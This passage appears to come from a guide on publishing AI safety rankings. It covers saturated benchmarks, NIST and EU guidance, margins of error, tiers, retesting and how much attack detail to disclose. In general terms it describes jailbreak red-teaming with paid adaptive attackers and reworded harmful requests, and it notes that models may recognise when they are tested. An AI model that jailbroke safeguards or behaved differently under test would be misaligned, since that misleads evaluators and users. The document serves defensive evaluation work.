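The easiest remedy is to stop using a saturated test to rank models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter, so a publisher can keep the old test as a pass-or-fail check to catch new models with serious problems, such as giving unsafe answers to 10% of blunt requests.

Anyone who retires a test should state the reason. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models on two older ability tests, MMLU and MATH-500. Saturation is a likely cause, but a developer might also drop a test to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a test is removed without explanation.

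Keeping prompts secret makes direct contamination harder. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. A stronger reason to doubt that it helps is that developers can tune their models to a familiar type of test without seeing its prompts. Using the test also makes it less secret, because a tester who sends prompts to a closed model through the developer's service reveals them to the developer. And while the prompts are secret, outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes or rerun the test.

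In blind test programmes, a neutral party controls the secret data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started one in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each score with its uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests.

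NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three opening tasks, all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE can't yet help anyone rank models by safety. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. AITE's practice of hiding test data from developers would suit safety prompts well, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested.

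Google DeepMind is working on the related problem of running secret tests on secret models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make private benchmark results more trustworthy.

The remaining option is to renew the prompts regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes automating much of this work by running existing attacks against a few development models, pooling the resulting prompts and selecting a subset that works well as a benchmark. Every model is then tested on the same prompts, and the publisher can repeat the process when they become too easy. The ranking should exclude the development models, since the method selects prompts partly for their success against those models.

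As with MLCommons' two versions, scores on new prompts can't be compared with earlier scores unless some of the same models are tested on both sets. Suppose models A and B had unsafe-response rates of 2% and 4% on the old prompts and have 6% and 12% on the new ones. A new model with a rate of 6% on the new prompts has matched A, not done three times worse, even though A's old rate was 2%. Downloadable models are the best choice for this overlap because the publisher can keep an exact copy, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a closed model. Carrying over some old prompts also helps, but only if they still separate models, because prompts that every model refuses can't show how much harder the new set is.

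### What to print

Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when designing it. For a safety ranking, the rule could be that the top five models share a place once fewer than two of the ten pairs among them differ in score by more than the error. Setting the rule in advance prevents a publisher from declaring saturation only when a favoured model loses its lead.

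For the third release in the invented ranking, the notice above the table could read:

> **This test is saturated as of this release.** The top five models share first place. They gave 0 to 4 unsafe answers to 300 plain requests, and no two of them differ by more than the margin of error. Their answers received different verdicts on only 4 prompts. A model with no unsafe answers could still have a true unsafe-answer rate of 1%. We have not checked whether these models had trained on the prompts or recognised the test. We will replace this set with new prompts in the next release, and we will run both sets on three of the current models.

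The table should list the tied models alphabetically and leave out decimal places, because readers will treat whichever model comes first as the winner. If the saturated test is part of an average, the publisher should also show the ranking without that test and name the tests that now determine the order of the top models.

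## What standards bodies and evaluators have proposed

Almost everything standards bodies have written about AI testing is voluntary or still in draft, so a publisher who prints a notice like that does so by choice. Much of it also concerns what models can do rather than how safely they behave, so anyone ranking models by safety has to work out which parts apply.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

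In January 2026 NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary, voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The comment period closed on 31 March. An international network of government institutes was still citing the draft in July.

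The last three of the draft's nine practices concern reporting. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as exact. The draft identifies the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items as sources of variation. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also warns that prompt format can change results in ways the analysis doesn't capture.

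That warning matters for safety rankings. In the earlier example, model B gave unsafe answers to 12 of 300 plain requests and 24 of the 300 reworded ones. A publisher who calculated the usual confidence interval from the plain requests would report 4% ± 2.2 points. The upper end of that range, 6.2%, is well below B's 8% rate of unsafe answers on the reworded requests.

Practice 3.2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. Readers could then see whether two models failed on the same prompts and make the paired comparison themselves. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Releasing them is harder for a safety test because they may contain working attacks and harmful answers. A publisher could release the verdict on each prompt and show the transcripts only to vetted reviewers.

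Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims and not generalise beyond what the test covered. A publisher who sent 300 blunt requests in English could report how often each model refused them, but couldn't call the top-ranked model the safest on the market.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 focuses on capability tests, although it notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. A capability tester tries to get the model's best performance, whereas the attacker in a safeguard test tries to get its worst behaviour, so the tester must also decide how hard the attacker should try. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft's advice on AI agents covers limits on the text an agent may process, its time and its costs, and rules for when to stop. A safety tester could describe an attack budget under the same headings.

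### What commenters asked NIST to add

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They also ask for systematic tests with reworded prompts and for reports that give the worst outcomes as well as the average.

They based these requests on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each task five times and also tested reworded instructions, changed data formats, and simulated faults such as timeouts. Agents often handled the faults well but failed when an instruction was reworded. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will behave more consistently.

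The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary and acknowledge using a limited set of benchmarks. The five hundred runs also amount to only about 36 per model across all the test conditions. Most importantly, the researchers were studying how reliably agents do their work, and a model could be erratic at customer service but steady at refusing harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reworded harmful requests, so their tests are more direct evidence that wording can change a safety ranking.

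Five runs are enough to detect widespread inconsistency but not to find every unreliable response. If a model fails a task 5% of the time, it will pass all five runs 77% of the time. Of 300 such tasks, about 68 would show at least one failure, so the tester would learn that the model is inconsistent but would miss most of the tasks it can fail.

Running every prompt five times is also expensive, and new prompts usually reduce the margin of error more than repeats do. A publisher could instead run all 300 prompts once and repeat 60 of them four more times, which would produce 540 answers rather than 1,500.

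The request for worst-case reporting fits safety rankings particularly well. Suppose two models each give 6 unsafe answers to 300 requests. All six of the first model's unsafe answers quote too much of a song. Four of the second model's do the same, but the other two give usable weapons instructions. Both models have an unsafe-response rate of 2%, but few people would call them equally safe.

The Princeton researchers measured severity by having an AI model check transcripts against set rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate how serious it was. A ranking could print the number of severe answers in its own column, but it shouldn't sort models by that number without a much larger test, since a result of 2 severe answers in 300 has a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 2.4%.

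The researchers also found that grading errors can make an agent look less reliable than it is. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent's predictions of its own success became more accurate. A safety judge that grades identical answers inconsistently, as Larsen's sometimes did, could likewise make a consistent model look erratic. A publisher can check for this by having the judge grade some stored answers twice.

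The Box Commons, a small organisation that promotes independent certification of AI behaviour, objects that NIST treats testing as a one-off event. It wants guidance on how often to repeat tests and which changes to a model should trigger a retest. It adds that insurers already use test results to price liability cover, so an outdated score could affect what a company pays.

EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 other civil-society organisations in asking for explicit civil-rights requirements and for tests in areas such as housing and lending. A refusal test would miss many problems in these areas. For example, a chatbot could give some applicants worse mortgage advice without receiving a harmful request.

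### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose name used to include "AI Safety Institutes", cited NIST's draft in July. It brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute announced the Network's first best-practice guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide gives voluntary advice to outside evaluators who use existing tests.

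The guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises people who test frontier models to check whether a benchmark is saturated before choosing it. It gives no threshold for saturation and doesn't explain what to do if a benchmark becomes saturated later. People who chose a leaderboard's tests in 2024 would therefore get little help deciding when to retire them.

The recommendations on measurement error are more useful. They are to run repeated trials, report confidence intervals or standard errors, calculate how many test items the comparison needs, and check AI judges against human marks on a representative sample of answers.

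One method the Network suggests for improving the judge's results is prediction-powered inference, which uses human marks to correct the judge's average. Suppose a judge marks 12 of 300 answers unsafe, or 4%. People then mark 100 of those answers, chosen at random, and find 6 unsafe where the judge found 4. The tester adds the 2-point difference to the judge's overall rate and gets 6%. If the people and the judge disagreed on only those 2 answers, the correction's margin of error is about 2.7 points. The human marks come from the published run, so this method avoids the problem with MLCommons' error rates, which came from a different set of prompts.

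The Network also wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why. That would help readers tell a test of Claude Mythos 5 from a test of Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. If a model's output mentions that the model may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it could affect the results.

But the guide excludes tests of safeguards (including automated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests), tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. Nearly every ranking in this reference falls under at least one of these exclusions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, so by that definition the guide doesn't cover any safety evaluations.

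Some of the Network's advice would also need adapting. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that testers who adjust prompts and settings use 70% to 80% of the test items for that work and keep the rest for the final score. With 300 harmful requests, that could leave 75 for the final test. A model with no failures on those 75 could still have a true failure rate of 4%, compared with 1% for a model with no failures on all 300. Testers who tune an attack need separate requests for the final test, but those who send plain requests without adjusting anything can score all 300.

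The guide's advice on comparing models is easier to apply. Evaluators should always use the same scoring rules and judges, but they can use different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The same approach suits adaptive attacks, in which the attacker has to send each model different prompts. The publisher can keep the comparison fair by using the same judge and giving the attacker the same goals and budget for every model.

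### Rules for developers, safeguards and benchmarks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a binding rule. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, not to universities or security companies that publish rankings.

As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a score reflects the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the test, such as a judge that often marks safe answers unsafe. External validity means the results carry over to real use. Reproducibility means someone who repeats the test gets a similar result.

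These principles apply to most of the problems with safety rankings. A rewording test is evidence about external validity, because real users won't all phrase their prompts as the tester did. Publishing the temperature, system instructions and judge settings makes a result easier to reproduce. The appendix also requires developers to assess whether their safeguards withstand adversarial attacks, including jailbreaks. But developers report mainly to the EU's AI Office, so someone comparing public model cards may never see the details.

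The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are voluntary but more specific about attackers. A developer following them first states which harmful outcomes the safeguards should prevent and which attackers they should stop. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans further assessment after release and justifies the overall conclusion.

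A ranking could likewise start by stating which attacker the safeguards should stop. Stopping a beginner with a day to spare and stopping an expert team with a month require different tests, and the same model might pass one and fail the other. Stating the attacker first also makes it harder for a publisher to choose an attack budget after seeing which one favours a preferred model.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers what developers disclose in model cards about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it report how they built and scored each test, how many times they ran it, and how uncertain the results are. Much of this would suit a safety ranking too. However, a test of a model's knowledge may not measure whether the model would share it, so a full STREAM report could still leave out how many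 attempts an attacker needs.

In BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues (2025) score benchmarks instead of models. They studied 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. They scored each benchmark on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Every benchmark had a significant risk in at least one of these areas.

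The longevity score is relevant to saturation, since a benchmark that developers can easily train on won't stay useful for long. A publisher could use the list of risks to check a new test before releasing it. The total scores deserve the same caution as any other ranking, because they depend on which risks the researchers included and how they weighted them.

### Formal standards and newer US documents

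ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary that NIST draws on and the Princeton researchers cite, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances. By that definition, a chatbot that helps with every harmful request is perfectly robust, so a publisher that uses the word should print the unsafe-response rate beside it.

NIST is trying to speed up formal standards by writing what it calls zero drafts. It develops each draft with public input and then submits it to a standards organisation, which can still change it. One zero draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, lists fields that developers should or could fill in. NIST (2025) asked for ways to make its templates more specific. Another zero draft, on AI testing, has only reached the outline stage. NIST plans to send it to a US committee, INCITS/AI, and then to the international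 committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

NIST released two more drafts in November 2026, both of which use "SI" ("super intelligence") where NIST used to write "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) proposes common terms for attacks, including attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. If publishers adopted them, readers could more easily tell whether two tests assumed the same kind of attacker. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, or how much a system improves what its users can do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Both drafts belong to a new 2400 series, so a final version of AI 800-2 may have a different number.

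White House officials said on 3 August that they had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but they didn't release the document, its metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Secrecy may make the tests harder to train for, but it also means outsiders can't use the framework to judge a ranking.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary commitments, should also get minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported in December 2026 that these will cover internal controls. They could include rules for recording and checking test results, but those rules wouldn't necessarily give the public more information.

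### Should everyone use the same test?

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised tools and for consistent checks against safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor set up the AI standards centre at NIST and now runs an AI company. Without common tests, readers can't compare the HarmBench scores in Stanford's and Microsoft's rankings, because the attacks and judges differ.

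NIST's August 2026 draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a voluntary four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own needs. Comments closed on 6 October. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards, presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

Customised tests would tell buyers more than a general safety score. A bank might test whether a chatbot reveals account details, while a school might test how it responds to a distressed child. But nobody could rank a model that passed the bank's test against one that passed the school's, and a developer could publicise whichever assessment was easiest.

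Regulators could also make a poor test compulsory. NIST still lists the validity and reliability of AI evaluations among its open research questions. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. If regulators had required every publisher to use the 300 plain requests from the earlier example, publishers would still have to use them in the third release, when the differences among the top five models were all within the error. Developers would also have a strong reason to train on those requests.

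Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that tasks for AI agents should stay difficult for frontier models. Tasks therefore have to be replaced as models improve, so the test set cannot be permanent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends preparing for contamination, acknowledging the limits of reused datasets, and comparing models with statistical methods.

Standardizing what publishers must disclose is safer than standardizing the prompts. Publishers can report a ranking's margin of error, judge error, attack budget and test date even if the prompts change every month. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly examines whether benchmarks report statistical uncertainty, agreement between evaluators and sensitivity to changes in the prompts, all of which can be reported for any set of questions.

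Disclosure rules can lock in mistakes too. If a rule required the textbook formula for the margin of error, publishers would have to report a margin of zero for every model with no recorded failures. The rule should instead require an interval that is reliable near zero and let publishers choose the method. A rule that fixed the attack budget at 100 attempts might become too lenient when automated attacks get cheaper. A rule requiring a curve of attack success against the number of attempts would stay useful longer. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard names particular attacks, so it will need the revisions FAR.AI plans.

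Cost limits how much any rule can require. Five wordings of 300 requests, run five times each, produce 7,500 answers per model, 25 times as many as one run of the original requests. A large company could afford that, but a university group might stop publishing. The Network does not specify which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. Reporting the attack budget and test date costs almost nothing, so a regulator could require those immediately and phase in the expensive tests.

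### Where requirements exist and where they are missing

| Subject | Existing guidance | Who must follow it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of error | NIST's AI 800-2 draft, the Network's guide and STREAM ask for them | Nobody; all three are voluntary | A duty to print margins in public rankings |
| Rewording | NIST's draft discusses sensitivity to prompts | Nobody | The systematic rewording test that the Princeton researchers want |
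| Adaptive attackers | The UK principles ask developers to state which attackers safeguards should stop, and the EU Code requires tests under adversarial pressure | Developers that sign the EU Code; the UK principles are voluntary | A shared way to report attack budgets, and coverage of safeguard tests in the Network's guide |
| Saturation | The Network tells evaluators to check before choosing a test | Nobody | A rule for when to declare a tie or retire a test |
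| Judge error | The Network asks for a check against human marks | Nobody | A duty to publish each judge's error rates |
| Validity and reproducibility | Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires both | Developers that sign the EU Code | A similar duty for independent publishers |
| Retesting | The UK principles ask for a plan for assessment after release | Nobody | An expiry date for published scores, and the guidance on repeat tests that The Box Commons wants from NIST |

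## Putting the disclosures together on one ranking page

Nobody has to print a tie, an attack budget or an expiry date, but all of them fit on one page. Suppose a publisher sends 1,200 plain harmful requests to each of three invented models, A, B and C. (The number is realistic, since MLCommons used 1,200 for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark.) A gives 12 unsafe answers, B gives 18 and C gives 60. An ordinary leaderboard would show this:

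| Place | Model | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 99.0% |
| 2 | B | 98.5% |
| 3 | C | 95.0% |

The publisher also rewords every request in five ways. On each model's worst wording, the unsafe-response rate is 9% for A, 4% for B and 11% for C. The publisher then pays attackers who adapt their prompts to each model's replies. They make five separate runs against each model, with a limit of $10,000 per run. They spend an average of $300 to break A and $50 to break C, and they never break B.

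A better page would look like this:

> **Refusal of harmful requests (version 3, English), tested 2–13 November 2026**
>
> A and B tied on plain requests, and C did worse. B held up best when we reworded the requests, and it was the only model our attackers couldn't jailbreak.

| Tier on plain requests | Model | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, worst of five rewordings | Average cost to break |
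|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1.5% (1.0–2.4%) | 4% | No break in five runs of $10,000 |
| 1 | A | 1.0% (0.6–1.7%) | 9% | $300 |
| 2 | C | 5.0% (3.9–6.4%) | 11% | $50 |

> We tested each model through its developer's paid service with the standard filters on. A "break" is one reusable attack that gets unsafe answers to at least 75% of the requests in one field. All three models answered at least 97% of 200 harmless requests. No developer paid for this test. The results expire on 13 May 2027, or earlier if a developer changes the model or its filters. The linked report contains the methods, corrections and older versions.

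A buyer who saw only the ordinary leaderboard would choose A. With the fuller page, the same buyer would probably choose B.

### The reason for each change

Model A leads model B by 0.5 points with a margin of error of 0.9, so they share a tier. Model C trails B by 3.5 points with a margin of 1.4, so it goes in a lower tier. Within a tier, the model that costs more to break is listed first. The publisher should set that rule before seeing any results.

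In the rewording column, A's rate rises from 1% to 9%, which is within the margin of error of C's 11%. B is clearly better than both. Reporting the worst of five wordings inflates each figure by up to about a point, since one wording will come out worst by chance, but that is too little to explain A's rise.

The attack column needs several runs per model. Suppose every dollar spent has the same chance of producing a break. If the publisher ran only one attack on each model, the costs of breaking two equally robust models would differ at least sixfold 29% of the time, so the gap between $300 and $50 could easily be luck. With five runs each, the average costs would differ at least sixfold less than 1% of the time. Many buyers won't care about this gap, because almost any attacker can afford $300.

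For B, the page gives the amount the attackers actually spent, rather than a calculated minimum like FAR.AI's.

People read every answer to the plain requests, so the page doesn't mention the AI judge. A's rate is so low that checking a sample wouldn't be enough. If people read 300 of the 1,188 answers that the judge passed and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed answers, or about 12, could still be unsafe, which would double A's rate. Reading all 3,600 answers at a minute each takes 60 hours, which most publishers can manage. They can leave the 18,000 answers to reworded requests to an AI judge and check a sample.

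### What to put on the page and what to link

Here are the fields in rough order of importance:

| Field | On the ranking page | In the linked report |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher tested | Model version, and whether filters were on | System instructions, reasoning level, temperature, limit on answer length |
| Scope | Kind of request and language | Number and source of original requests, results by hazard |
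| Result | Tier, rate and margin | Verdict on each prompt, margins between pairs of models |
| Attackers | Cost or attempts, and the limit | Attackers' experience, kinds of attack, success at each budget |
| Rewording | Rate on the worst wording | All five rates, and checks that the meaning stayed the same |
| Dates | Test dates and expiry | Log of changes |
| Harmless requests | Share answered | The requests, and which ones each model refused |
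| Interests | Who paid | Rules on conflicts of interest |
| Judge | A warning, if its errors could change a tier | Four counts per model: unsafe answers caught and missed, safe answers passed and flagged |

The setup comes first because every number depends on it. Under the rules in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how a system turns a prompt into an answer, such as a new system prompt or temperature, creates a different system.

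FAR.AI's leaderboard shows why a ranking page should list its test settings and not rely on a phrase like "same conditions". The *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announcement describes the test conditions as identical. But in the full report, Timm and colleagues explain that they screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning but ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. They also allowed Gemini much shorter answers than the other three. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so the difference in reasoning favoured Grok and Gemini, the two models that lost, and disclosing it makes FAR.AI's result more convincing.

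Gray Swan states the attack limit well on its tracker, labeling its chemical and biological tests "Chance of a break within one attempt".

The row on harmless requests shows when a model refuses everything. MLCommons acknowledges that such a model could do well on its benchmark, though it expects this to be rare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index on 1 December whose score reflects both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

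ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark for AI models, has conflict-of-interest rules worth copying. Its staff and board members must disclose any stake in a lab whose models they test, and must stay out of decisions about that lab. Sponsors get no unpublished test data, and an independent academic panel reviews the scoring.

Reuel and colleagues made the plain-language summary the default view of their Evaluation Cards, with fixed fields for what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Policy specialists had told them in interviews that policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. The interviewees liked the cards, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested how well people use them.

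People will also quote results without the page they came from. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a grade to include the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date they looked it up. They also forbid comparisons between versions or languages. MLCommons can enforce these rules through its trademark, but a university group probably can't. Any publisher can still offer a sentence for others to copy, such as "B shared the top tier on plain requests and withstood five attacks of $10,000 each (version 3, English, November 2026)."

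### Tiers and overall winners

One workable rule is to assign tier 1 to every model that no other model clearly beats, then repeat with the remaining models for each lower tier. This rule can put two models in different tiers even when neither is clearly better. Suppose a fourth model, D, gave 30 unsafe answers to the plain requests. D would be clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. It would go in tier 2, although B is in tier 1, and C would drop to tier 3. The linked report should therefore let readers compare any two models directly.

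Naming tiers with adjectives makes the boundaries between tiers more of a problem. MLCommons' FAQ describes "Good" in one answer as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level, so a developer could quote one description and a critic the other. Numbered tiers avoid this, but they are as relative as MLCommons' grades, so the page still has to show the rate beside the tier.

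Deciding whether to name an overall winner is harder. In the specimen, B is clearly better than A on two measures and not clearly worse on the other, so the publisher can recommend B over A without deciding how much each measure matters. If A had given 3 unsafe answers to the plain requests instead of 12, it would be clearly better than B on that measure and clearly worse on the other two. A school worried about careless pupils might then choose A, while a company that expects attackers should choose B. A publisher that averaged the columns to name one winner would be deciding for both of them how much each measure matters.

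MLCommons lets others combine its grades if they cite each one and explain the method, but it doesn't endorse the result. A results page for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark shows each system's grades for plain and attacked prompts side by side. The layout is good, but the page uses names like "De-Identified System 11", so a buyer can't act on the grades.

### When to test again

| Trigger | What to do |
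|---|---|
| New model or version | Run every test and add a new row. Never carry the old score over. |
| Changed safeguards or default settings | Mark the old row "superseded" the same day, then run every test again. |
| New class of attack | Repeat the attack test on every model in the table within the same few weeks. |
| Expiry date | Retest, or move the row to an archive. |

Changed safeguards are the easiest trigger to miss because the model's name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted it on 12 June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on 1 July with the jailbreak fixed. By then, a test from 10 June would have described safeguards that were no longer in use. FAR.AI tested Fable 5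 in the week of 13 July, so its result covers the repaired version.

Each row needs its own test date. Timm and colleagues present their results as of the week of 13 July, but they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June. The two-week gap probably made no difference for that model, but it would have for Fable 5.

Developers don't always announce changes, so a publisher should also run a small check every month. The publisher could send each model 300 plain requests chosen at random. A model whose true rate of unsafe answers is 1% should give about 3, and it would give 9 or more by chance only 0.4% of the time. If the rate had risen to 5%, the model would give 9 or more about 97% of the time. The check would usually miss a rise from 1% to 2%, so it can't replace a full retest.

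A new class of attack creates a conflict between fairness and safety. Developers need to know about it, but once they do, they can block that particular attack before the retest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, and they propose one modelled on cybersecurity. A ranking could use such a system and still be fair. The publisher tests every model, tells all the developers on the same day, and tests again after a fixed period. It then prints both results, for example "broken for $40 on 3 December, not broken on 17 December". Readers learn how vulnerable the model was and how quickly the developer fixed it.

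### Recording corrections

A log should separate corrections, which fix the publisher's mistakes, from updates, which reflect a change in the model or test and replace results that were right for their date. When a correction raises a developer's score, the model hasn't become any safer.

Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), for a benchmark of AI models, is a good example of a public record. It has dated entries for the models that the developers added or archived, and it notes when they moved the benchmark to new software. A safety ranking should also give the score before and after each change. For instance:

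> **24 November 2026, correction.** We mistakenly tested C with its filters off and have repeated the test. Its unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 60 to 22, which moves it from tier 2 to tier 1. We checked the settings for A and B and found no similar mistake. The old table is in the archive.

The check on A and B matters a lot because developers complain about mistakes that hurt them and have little reason to report mistakes that help. If a publisher fixes only what developers complain about, scores will slowly drift upwards. Whenever the publisher finds a mistake in one model's test, it should look for the same mistake in the others, and anyone should be able to report a mistake.

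Showing developers their results before publication is still sensible. FAR.AI sent companies its full report in advance so they could correct factual errors. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before it published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, and under its policy for the main AILuminate benchmark, it aims to give them a practice test as well. The publisher should log any score that changes after a developer comments.

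Developers shouldn't be able to withdraw a model after seeing a bad score, because the weakest models would then disappear from the ranking and the average would look better than it is. NIST promises in its *AITE Overview* to post results for every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. If a publisher has to leave a model out, for example because its licence forbids testing, the page should list it as "tested, result withheld".

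### How much of the attack to publish

Publishing attack prompts would let anyone check the attack column. It would also give the prompts to people who want to misuse the models, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts. Publishing the judge's settings would create the same problem.

MLCommons keeps most of this private. For its jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall grade and resilience gap, along with the judge's scoring rules and error rates. They withhold the names of the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code, and the judge's component models, instructions and thresholds. MLCommons keeps the full record and gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access. So far, a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is useful, but a review from outside MLCommons would be more convincing.

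Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models. They plan to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

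For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results for individual hazards, because it has agreed to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error and can't yet calculate good ones. This caution is reasonable, since each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard, and a model with no unsafe answers could still have a true unsafe rate of about 12%. But the judge's errors also affect the overall grades, which MLCommons did publish.

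MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but it took the original requests from its public practice set, so a developer could train on those requests without seeing the attacks. It plans to use its private set in future.

FAR.AI's public report leaves out some details of the successful jailbreaks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This lets more people check FAR.AI's work, but it also lets the companies FAR.AI ranks see the missing details. A developer may then do well on the same attacks only because it has read the full report, so FAR.AI will need new attacks for each round.

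Neither arrangement helps buyers and journalists, who have to trust whoever got access. On the day of the test, the publisher can post a separate cryptographic fingerprint for each prompt, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the prompt. When it retires the prompts, it can release those that are no longer dangerous, and anyone can check them against their fingerprints. In the meantime, an outside auditor could recheck 100 withheld verdicts chosen at random. If all 100 were right, the share of wrong verdicts would probably be below 3%. The page could then name the auditor and give that figure.

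### Redactions by developers

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies see more than the publisher of a ranking can, but the companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

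Some redaction is necessary, since a report might contain a working attack or a trade secret. But readers can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides a failure. When a ranking uses a report that the developer could redact, the ranking's publisher should say so, and should state whether the developer did redact it and whether the evaluator thinks the missing material would change the conclusion. SecureBio follows a similar rule in its own assessments, disclosing which model configurations it had access to, for how long, and how any limits on that access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

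The ranking page should print both the test date and the publication date so that readers can see the delay between them. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than eleven weeks, so a report delayed by two months could come out just as the model it covers is replaced.

### Do caveats give weak developers cover?

C's developer could point to all these margins and argue that safety rankings are too uncertain to take seriously. A vague caveat such as "results may vary" makes that argument easy, because it applies equally to every model in the table. The publisher can counter it by saying "C is worse than A and B on plain requests, and the margin of error is too small to explain the difference." A publisher should therefore state which differences are reliable, as well as which aren't.

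In the specimen, the ordinary leaderboard hides a weakness that the full page shows. A's developer could advertise it as the safest model, and readers of the leaderboard would not know that an attacker can break it for $300.

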